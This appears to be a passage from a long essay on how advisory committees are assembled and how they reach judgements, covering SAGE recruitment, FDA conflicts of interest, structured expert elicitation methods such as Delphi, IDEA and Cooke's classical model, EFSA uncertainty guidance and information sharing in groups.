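SAGE's organisers tended to invite people they already knew. The UK government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, drew up the first list with the secretariat, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), part of the report of the public inquiry into Covid-19. They looked for expertise in the most relevant fields and included people who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola, but they had no "systematic process" to make the group diverse. Vallance acknowledged the tendency to pick "known" experts and the risk it carried. The Scottish government built its own advisory group through existing networks and relationships, and none of the members had direct expertise in health economics or ethics.

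Overlap was probably greatest in the sub-group that modelled the epidemic. Leon Danon, a University of Bristol modeller who took part, told the inquiry that people from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and that this made its advice less robust. More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's work over two years, but that total is a poor guide to how many independent judgements ministers had in March 2020 on how fast the epidemic was spreading.

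The organisers had reasons for working this way. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science sub-group, said there was no time or money for a systematic search at the start, and that only people who could set aside their jobs and home commitments could do much of the work, which was usually unpaid. Whitty warned that a group representing every possible interest would have less chance to debate the science. Hallett accepted Whitty's point and judged that SAGE had worked well overall. Her evidence that narrow recruitment weakened the advice comes from participants' accounts, since nobody compared members' errors.

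She recommended that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts from all four UK nations willing to serve, and refresh it regularly through open calls for applications. In March 2026 the government replied, in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), that a register for SAGE already exists and that officials will refresh it and review how they select experts during the year. But it described open calls as only a "longer-term ambition", because they might attract a great many applications, which staff would have to assess, and the register must stay small enough to use in a crisis.

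Those burdens are real, but they would fall between emergencies, when the government has time. It could begin with the narrower calls it also mentions, which would target particular gaps. Without open calls, the people who keep the register will mostly add names they know, so it may largely reproduce the existing network.

A little evidence suggests that applicants from outside such networks are no worse. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested 76 experts for a study of the Great Barrier Reef and found no clear difference in accuracy or calibration among those recruited through professional networks, conferences, recommendations or advertisements. However, only seven had answered an advertisement.

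### Whether status predicts good judgement

Choosing well-known experts would make sense if reputation were a good sign of accuracy. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether it is with 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on subjects such as public health, frog ecology and weed control. The participants ranged from near-novices to people with fifty years of experience. After brief introductions, they privately rated how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then gave them five to ten factual questions from their own field, with known answers. The participants answered the questions, discussed them, and answered again.

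The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most of them had first met that day and had heard each person's career summarized in about a minute. People with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop. But the ratings did little to predict who would be right. In the first round of answers, highly rated people were somewhat more accurate in four workshops and somewhat less accurate in two, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

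Each workshop was small, so a modest relationship between status and accuracy could easily have gone undetected. With 20 people, a correlation must be about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The average of the six results, weighted by the number of participants, is a correlation of about 0.18 in favour of the better-regarded experts, both before and after discussion. Status may therefore help predict accuracy, but it would explain only about 3% of the variation.

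The average answer after discussion did about as well as the best-regarded person in each workshop, or better, though in one workshop that person slightly beat the average. Burgman and colleagues conclude that a sponsor who wants to know which experts are accurate has to test them.

A sponsor can still reasonably require relevant knowledge from every member. Everyone in the workshops worked in or near the field, and the researchers note that experts generally estimate facts in their own subject better than laypeople. They also scored best guesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether eminent people know how sure to be. In the Great Barrier Reef study, experts who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who had published nothing. Among candidates with relevant knowledge, fame is a poor reason to prefer one over another,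 and the sponsor would do better to consider what each would add to the group's range of expertise.

### How the mix of professions changes the answer

A panel's advice is related to its mix of professions. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, studied 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016 at which FDA panels considered whether to recommend new medical devices. Physicians held three-quarters of the voting seats. After adjustment for experience and other factors, other experts, such as engineers, epidemiologists and bioethicists, had about 2.4 times the physicians' odds of voting against a device rather than for it. Biostatisticians, counted separately, did not differ clearly from physicians. Members who had attended more meetings were also more likely to vote against a device.

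The study cannot show who was right. Physicians may be too fond of new devices, or they may know better what their patients need. Either way, an FDA official should give less weight to a large majority on a panel of physicians than to an equally large majority that includes engineers and epidemiologists.

Panels with a higher share of biostatisticians were more often unanimous. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues read this as a sign that statisticians help a panel agree. That agreement is useful if it comes from statisticians explaining the data correctly, but if the other members just defer to them, the panel is relying on one or two people's judgement and its unanimous vote looks stronger than it is.

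### Conflicts of interest and votes at the FDA

A member may also share the errors of a company that pays her. The FDA's drug committees provide the best evidence, because members declare their financial ties and vote on the record.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of them. The researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about particular drugs and compared people with and without ties inside the same meeting, so that differences between drugs would not distort the result. People with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The ratio was 1.20 for ties to a competitor and 0.74 for ties to the drug's own maker. Only 11 meetings could contribute to the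 last estimate, and its interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is too wide to show whether people with ties to the maker were more or less likely to vote for the drug.

Oddly, people with money from a competitor favoured the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may already have screened out people with the strongest ties to the maker, or that anyone with a tie is friendly to the industry in general. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result.

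Pham-Kanter used far more data in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysing 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated members with ties only to the company whose product was under review from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members with ties only to that company had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members with ties to both showed no significant difference (1.16 times the odds). For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high.

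The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities. Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the company. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company and 84% for members who sat only on that company's advisory board.

Ties to several companies may bias a member less than ties to one, because her income does not depend on any single firm and approving one firm's product may hurt another that pays her. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that people who received honoraria from both the company and its competitors were even less likely to vote for the company than people with no ties. But failing to find a bias does not show there is none, and ties to competing companies would not cancel out an interest that all drug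 companies share, such as lenient standards of proof.

The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) found no significant difference between experts with and without conflicts in 5,719 votes on drug approvals from 1997 to 2012. Those with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and those without 62.6%. This result can be reconciled with Pham-Kanter's, because 89% of conflicts in the institute's data for 2002 to 2012 involved a competitor, so only about one in nine was with the drug's maker alone. If only experts in that smaller group lean towards the maker, and by the 11 percentage points that Pham-Kanter found, the average approval rate for everyone with a conflict would rise by little more than one point, which is close to the gap the institute observed.

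The researchers also had ties to interested parties. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline sat on the Searle institute's board of overseers.

None of these studies proves that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already admires its drug. Whether money or admiration explains her votes matters more for her reputation than for readers of the advice. If she votes for the company's products 84% of the time, her vote for this one is weaker evidence of its merits either way.

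Because few people on each panel have such ties, the effect on results is usually small. In Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of participants had a conflict. Even if all of them had ties only to the drug's maker, an 11-point increase in their support would raise the whole panel's support by less than 1.5 points. The effect can be larger when many members have ties and the vote is close. In 2005, an FDA panel considered three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. According to Lurie and colleagues, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market if the members who had taken fees had not voted.

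### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for conflicts of interest. Members declare their ties but keep their seats, and readers are supposed to discount the advice accordingly, though few could say by how much. In January 2002 the FDA began asking for more detailed disclosures at meetings about specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly all members then gave the type and value of their ties, but the share of members with conflicts hardly changed. Members had named the competitor in 54% of conflicts before the change, but did so in only 1% afterward because the new rules did not require it.

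Disclosure also misses ties that nobody asks about. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the members who represent patients and the public on FDA drug committees. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these members was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the funders included the maker of the drug under review. Committees often heard nothing of these ties. About 2% of the FDA's disclosure form covers them, under the heading "Other Involvements". At 27% of meetings, officials permit a member to take part despite the appearance of partiality, but the FDA has never published those permissions. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

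Members also cannot be relied on to correct for their own interests. The New York Times describes a survey of radiation oncologists in which only 5% thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues.

Recusal means that a member with a conflict steps aside from the questions it touches but stays on the committee, which keeps her knowledge available for everything else. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* applied recusal section by section, and its table lists each author's ties beside the sections on which she did not vote. The vice-chair, who had stakes in two companies, did not vote on six sections, and the chair had no ties. A recused member who stays in the room can still persuade others, so recusal works better when she also leaves the discussion. At the FDA, in the years that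 Lurie and colleagues studied, only 1% of members' appearances led to a recusal from the meeting, and the transcripts explained 4 of the 22 cases.

Exclusion keeps a person with a conflict of interest off the body altogether. At that time, the FDA automatically barred anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, invested in an affected company. Below that level, it could grant a waiver. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains that officials had to find that the interest was too small to threaten the member's integrity and that the need for the member's services outweighed the conflict. The second condition is easy to meet when officials have not looked hard for anyone else. In 2007, Congress limited the number of waivers.

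### Whether exclusion removes the best-informed experts

Drug companies want advice from the same people the FDA does. The Searle institute cites a survey in which about 60% of academic medical researchers said industry had contributed to their most important work, and the head of the FDA's drug centre complained that the 2007 limits made vacancies hard to fill. Lurie and colleagues mention a 2005 meeting on whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart. No cardiologist sat on the panel, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The panel backed the drug, but weeks later outside researchers reported more deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. The drug never reached the market.

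*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), a study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, provides the best statistical support for the objection to excluding members with conflicts of interest. After Congress in effect excluded them, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often, presumably the opposite of what Congress expected. Members' expertise also predicted their votes better than their financial ties did.

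This is a serious drawback, but not a decisive one. A comparison of votes before and after a law cannot fully separate the law's effects from changes in the drugs that companies submitted, and more votes for approval are a fault only if the drugs did not deserve them. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, differences in standing among people who all knew the field had little to do with accuracy, so a panel that replaces its most prominent cardiologist with a less prominent one may lose very little. The muraglitazar panel had no cardiologist at all, which is a much larger loss, and the FDA could have avoided it by lining up a replacement.

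Replacements without conflicts do seem to exist in most fields. On seven of the 16 committees that Lurie and colleagues studied, members had conflicts at no more than 20% of their appearances, compared with 51% on the anaesthetics committee. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* found that members with conflicts cast about a third of the gastrointestinal committee's votes before 2006 and 6.5% between 2011 and 2015, after which their share rose to about 10%.

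If no replacement exists, the committee can hear the expert as a witness. She presents what she knows, answers questions, and leaves before the members discuss their conclusions. The FDA already invites guest speakers, although in the period that Lurie and colleagues covered it did not require them to declare their ties. A witness has less influence than a member, but after she leaves, the members may make a mistake that only she could have corrected. The committee can reduce that risk by sending her its draft for factual comments and publishing her reply.

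Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the rules should depend on the kind of tie. She told Relias Media that a rule based on a simple count of ties would lose "some good along with the bad". The case for exclusion is strongest for people with a stake in the one company whose product is under review, especially those on its advisory board. Ties to several companies are less worrying in a single member, but a sponsor must also consider the whole panel. On the lung disease panel, nearly everyone had ties to the same three companies, yet each member could have said that she did not depend on any one of them. In fields where a few companies employ or fund many of the leading researchers, as in AI, a sponsor may have to accept some conflicts and make sure that members without them hold the chair and most of the seats.

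Rules on financial conflicts of interest don't cover a member who has built her career on one side of a scientific dispute. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, on the FDA's committees, treats such "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflicts. Excluding everyone with a firm view would leave few people who had thought hard about the question. A sponsor can instead appoint people with opposing views, whose errors are less likely to be in the same direction, and fill the remaining seats with experts from neighbouring fields who have no stake in the dispute.

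## Collecting and combining judgements before the discussion

A committee benefits from its members' different knowledge only if somebody records their answers before they influence one another. Suppose four members would privately put a risk at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, an average of 40%. The most senior member speaks first and says 10%, and each of the others moves halfway towards that. The chair hears 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average has dropped to 25%, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures has halved. The committee now seems less worried and more united, although nobody has produced any evidence.

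If members write down their estimates before they hear one another, the chair can see each member's original view and knows whom to ask for reasons. Members can still change their minds afterwards, and the chair can collect a second set of estimates to see how far the discussion moved the group. If the CDC director's advisers had written down their probabilities of a swine flu pandemic in 1976, he could have learned far more than he did from his telephone calls.

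Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model are well-known versions. They differ mainly in how much the experts may talk to each other and in whether everyone's answer counts equally.

### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In its classic form, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends them written questions, and they reply with estimates and reasons. The facilitator then circulates the answers without names, and the experts revise their own. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* (Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses, which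 gives every expert equal weight in the final answer.

Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can defer to a famous colleague. But people may still move towards the middle answer simply because it is in the middle, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the answer is right. Experts who cannot talk to each other may also keep interpreting the same question differently.

### The IDEA protocol

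The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion to deal with that problem. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgements about biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the protocol in enough detail for a secretariat to follow.

They recommend 10 to 20 participants and an opening meeting at which a facilitator explains the questions. From then until the discussion, participants may consult anybody except one another. For each quantity, participants give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best guess, then state how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between their two limits. They give the limits first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The organisers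 hold back background data until after the first round so that nobody fixes on a figure in the briefing.

Since participants choose their own confidence levels, an analyst converts their ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. Suppose a participant's best guess is 50, and they are 60% sure that the true value is between 20 and 110. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60. The distances increase from 30 and 60 to 40 and 80, so the new range is 10 to 130. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method reduced overconfidence.

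Participants then see everyone's ranges under code names and discuss them. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower, but does not try to bring the group to agreement. Afterwards each participant privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst averages these with equal weights.

In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on a reef off Australia. All but one put it at 0.5 or less, but one estimate was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion helped, but using the median instead of the mean would have removed most of the error in the first round. In the wider Great Barrier Reef study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA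 protocol* found that pooled answers almost always beat individual ones and that the second round improved both.

Preparation takes between two weeks and four months, and collecting the answers takes another two to six weeks, so the process suits a standing committee better than a group that has to advise ministers within days. A group that meets in person can answer 15 to 20 questions in a day, provided someone has already written them well.

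### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed in the late 1980s that analysts test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Scientists have since used his method to advise on nuclear safety, ice sheets and, for more than twenty years, the erupting volcano on Montserrat.

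Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the sponsor cares about. The test questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the model to find out which foods make people ill, points out that experts are supposed to give ranges that contain most of these answers, not to know the answers themselves.

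For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. The three values mark off four intervals, and if she is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The analyst then measures how far her results depart from those shares. With *N* test questions, let *s* be the share of true answers that fell into an interval and *p* the share that should have. The relative entropy is the sum, over the four intervals, of

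*s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

The relative entropy is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. If the expert is well calibrated, 2*N* times the relative entropy roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Two experts who each answer ten test questions might do as follows:

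| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | about 0.01 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | about 0.8 |

Five of the ten answers fell outside A's ranges, when only one should have. Her relative entropy is 0.53, which gives a test statistic of 2 × 10 × 0.53 = 10.6 and a p-value of 0.014. Two of the ten answers fell outside B's ranges, which could easily happen to a well-calibrated expert. B's relative entropy is 0.044, which gives a test statistic of 0.89 and a p-value of 0.83.

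Ten questions is a small sample for the chi-squared approximation, which also requires the questions to be independent. If several depend on the same fact, an expert who misjudges it will miss them all and look less well calibrated than she is. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) offers a correction, and notes that the weights depend on the size of the scores, not only their order.

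An expert could protect her calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also gives her an information score. For each question, he takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% on each side. He then calculates how much more concentrated her answer is than an even spread over that interval. Suppose the extended interval runs from 0 to 100. If A answers 40, 50 and 60, her information score is 1.15. If B answers 30, 50 and 70, a range twice as wide, his score is 0.55.

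An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score. If those answers are typical, A's product is 0.014 × 1.15 = 0.016 and B's is 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46. A gets about 3% of the weight and B gets 97%, even though A's ranges were half as wide. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains that calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

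The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score and gives no weight to experts who score below it. The analyst chooses the minimum that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions. The panel's answer to each target question is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

### How experts do on the tests

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. About three-quarters of these experts did so badly that a well-calibrated expert would have had less than a 5% chance of doing as badly. Government agencies and other clients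 had hired them for their knowledge of the subject.

To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the experts' answers to each test question among imaginary experts, a thousand times for each study. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have been higher than 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Some experts are better than others at judging how much they know, though the researchers estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

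### Whether weighting helps on new questions

Weights that suit the test questions may not suit other questions. Researchers can rarely check this against the target questions, because experts are usually consulted when the answers are unknown. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split (45 for a study with ten questions). Weighted panels did better than equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. In the later collection they did better in 42 of 49, which would almost never happen by chance if the two methods were equally good.

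Those wins are on a score that multiplies calibration by information. On calibration alone, the weighted panels did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 on the held-back questions compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The weighted panels won because their information scores in the 33 studies were about twice as high, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. A sponsor who mainly fears overconfidence therefore has little reason to abandon equal weights, but one who needs a narrower range can get it from a weighted panel, with slightly worse calibration.

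Critics object that Cooke's supporters judge the model by the same formula that sets its weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier comparison, in which weighting beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. Colson and Cooke respond with a different measure. In another team's cross-validation, the weighted panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons. This result is useful support, but the comparisons come from repeatedly splitting a few dozen studies, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would.

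Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that weighted combinations did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting in one analysis and none in a larger one. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

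Cooke replies that Clemen, Lin and Cheng removed one test question at a time, which biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. It lands heads five times and tails five times, so the experts get equal weights and the panel's combined probability of heads is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a question always shifts weight towards whoever got that question wrong. Cooke has an obvious stake in the answer, but his argument is sound. It explains why those tests may have missed an advantage of weighting, though it does not show how large the advantage is.

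A panel's weights can also depend heavily on which test questions the analyst chose. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of 560 splits of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the split. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the usual form of weighting performed exactly as the best single expert did, which implies that this person had all the weight. One of those panels had 21 members. A sponsor who recruits 21 people for their different knowledge but uses only one person's judgements loses the protection that their different errors would have provided.

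Asking experts for ranges seems to matter more than giving some experts more weight. The CDC asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but averaging their whole distributions and then taking the median gave a number close to 200, with or without weights. Across all the studies, averaging the median estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as using that of a weighted one, so weighting added fairly little.

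The same finding counts against the common shortcut of averaging the limits of experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging their distributions gives a much wider range, from about 0 to 11. Colson and Cooke report that when Bamber and colleagues averaged experts' limits, the resulting panels failed the calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies. IDEA normally averages limits too. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against this method but keep it because it is quick and participants understand it. A committee that publishes its ranges should average the distributions, even though this takes more work.

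### Training, teams and scores in the Good Judgment Project

Cooke's model selects among experts as they are, but it may also be possible to improve them. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their Good Judgment Project won and outperformed the simple average of the crowd.

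The project tried three methods, which *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* calls training, teaming and tracking. Training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average their estimates when they had several. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Teaming let forecasters share information and argue about their reasons. Tracking meant scoring everyone and grouping the top 2%, the "superforecasters", together. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that all three improved calibration and resolution.

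The evidence for training and teams is good because the organisers assigned people to them at random. They chose the superforecasters for their scores, so it is harder to tell how much of the superforecasters' later success came from talent and how much from working with other talented people. Luck was not the main explanation, since about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year.

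Most of the forecasters were volunteers, and their questions usually had answers within months. An advisory committee gets far less practice and feedback. It could still use the same training, which costs almost nothing, and the same team arrangement, in which people discussed the evidence freely but each submitted their own probability.

### What EFSA asks of its panels

EFSA has gone further than most official bodies in making elicitation routine. It only assesses risks, and the European Commission and EU governments decide what to allow. Its panels of outside scientists give opinions on pesticides, additives, animal diseases and much else, and smaller working groups usually write the drafts. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) covers Delphi, Cooke's model and the Sheffield method, in which experts meet and settle on a single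 distribution with a facilitator's help.

Four years later EFSA made uncertainty analysis compulsory. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires every assessment to name the sources of uncertainty and state their combined effect on the conclusion. Panels should quantify as much of that effect as they can and list what they had to leave out. They must also define each question precisely enough that someone could, at least in principle, find the true answer. When a panel follows a standard procedure, as it often does for products that need approval, it need only report that it looked for unusual uncertainties and found none.

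Every assessor should have basic training in probability, and each panel and working group should include at least one person trained in the guidance. The written record lists the experts and their evidence, reasoning and judgements, but not who said what. Panels should judge how probable a harm is, but not whether people should accept it, so they should avoid words such as "negligible" that imply both.

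EFSA tested a draft of these rules in *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, which covered pregnant farm animals. Few countries recorded how often pregnant animals were slaughtered, so experts estimated that about 3% of slaughtered dairy cows were in the last third of pregnancy. The panel also judged it 66 to 99% likely that foetuses at that stage cannot consciously feel pain or distress. Although wide, this range is more informative for officials than "unlikely to suffer" because it includes a chance of up to about one in three that the foetuses can feel pain or distress.

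Sahlin and colleagues report that working groups often use a "semi-formal" method, a shortened form of the Sheffield method that fits into ordinary meetings. Enrolment in EFSA's courses suggests that its scientists find the Sheffield method more practical than Cooke's model. Of 149 participants in 2022 and 2023, 24 took the course on the Sheffield method and five took the course on running Cooke's model. *Commissioned training in Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2025) announces a further four-year programme. Neither the Sheffield method nor its shortened form uses test questions to weight the experts, so a panel that relies on them produces probabilities that someone could check later but has no evidence at the time that its members are well calibrated.

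### Objections to test questions and numbers

An expert who can estimate last year's salmonella counts may be no better than her colleagues at judging a new disease. Analysts can partly address this by choosing test questions close to the target question. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* tested its experts on past changes in food prices before asking them about future ones. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to describe each target question as an experiment that someone could in principle carry out, which often brings to mind similar experiments whose results are not yet published.

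Weighting members by their test scores works best where the future resembles the past. In 1988 an analyst could have tested Southwood's working party on the spread of scrapie between flocks, but a good score would have been weak evidence that a member could judge whether BSE could infect people, because the main doubt was whether the two diseases were alike. Many forecasts about AI raise the same problem. The shuffling experiment shows that experts' skill carries over from one test question to another, but not that it carries over to the questions an advisory body needs answered. For unprecedented dangers, a test can identify members who are wildly overconfident in general, but it is a poor basis for giving one member all the weight.

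In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), Benford and colleagues argue that a committee that cannot tell 15% from 25% should give a range, and widen it until it fits what the members believe. This is their reply to many scientists' worry that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports. If there is no evidence at all, the committee should not give a probability, but then it cannot draw a conclusion either. They also argue that leaving numbers out passes the job to somebody less qualified, because an official who reads that a risk is "low" has to decide how low before she can act, and she knows less about the evidence than the committee does. Members may also agree on the word "low" when one means 1% and another means 20%, and they will not discover the disagreement until they write down figures.

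These replies are convincing for the committee's own work. A minister who repeats the advice may still leave out the range, but uncertainty expressed in vague words can be lost in the same way, as the reassurances about British beef showed.

Experts' reluctance to take tests may be the hardest obstacle. Hemming and colleagues warn organisers to expect scepticism and discomfort with numbers. A professor who has agreed to serve unpaid may not want to learn that her judgement will be given a weight of 3%, or zero, and colleagues who joined as equals expect an equal say. Code names and unattributed records reduce the embarrassment. Cooke and colleagues say more about the practical hurdles: good test questions take a lot of work, and the analyst needs enough mathematics to explain the method to officials, who then have to explain it to their superiors.

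A committee can avoid much of this resistance by testing its members without weighting them. Each member would see her own results privately before answering the target questions, and would learn that her 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. The committee would then combine the answers with equal weights. In the cross-validation studies, equal weights were if anything better calibrated than performance weights. The committee could publish the group's overall test results so that readers know how far to trust its ranges. Individual scores should stay with independent staff, because a minister could use a low score as a reason to remove an awkward member.

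## Discussion and voting: how members influence one another

Written estimates show a chair how much her members disagree, but finding out why takes discussion, which can help a good deal. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts and votes to model how FDA committees learned during their meetings between 2007 and 2020. They estimate that halving or eliminating deliberation time would usually make the committees' recommendations considerably worse. However, their model covers only what members learn by questioning the FDA and the product's maker. It assumes that members have no private knowledge to share with one another, and groups are bad at sharing such knowledge.

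### Talking about what everybody knows

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example of how a group can miss the right answer even though its members hold all the facts between them. Three judges must choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is clearly better. All three judges know all of A's weaknesses and all of B's strengths. But each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, and no two judges know the same ones. Each judge therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses in A, and the reverse in B, and prefers B.

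Psychologists call this a hidden profile. If the judges voted immediately, they would all choose B. Giving extra weight to the most confident judge would not help, because all three favour the wrong candidate. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes the same point about three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. The judges can discover that A is better only by telling one another what they know.

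Groups often fail to pool what their members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who in the 1980s began hidden-profile experiments, which split the relevant facts among group members, found that groups spent more time on facts everyone already knew than on facts only one member knew. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups and found that groups that shared more information performed better. A separate meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile experiments, summarised in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split up than when every member had all of them.

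Simple probability explains part of the problem. If each member independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one member knows comes up 40% of the time. In a group of three, a fact that everyone knows comes up unless all three leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. On a panel of twelve, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, but a fact that only one member knows still has a 40% chance. In the 65 experiments, larger groups also talked for longer and spent a greater share of the time on shared facts, which fits this explanation.

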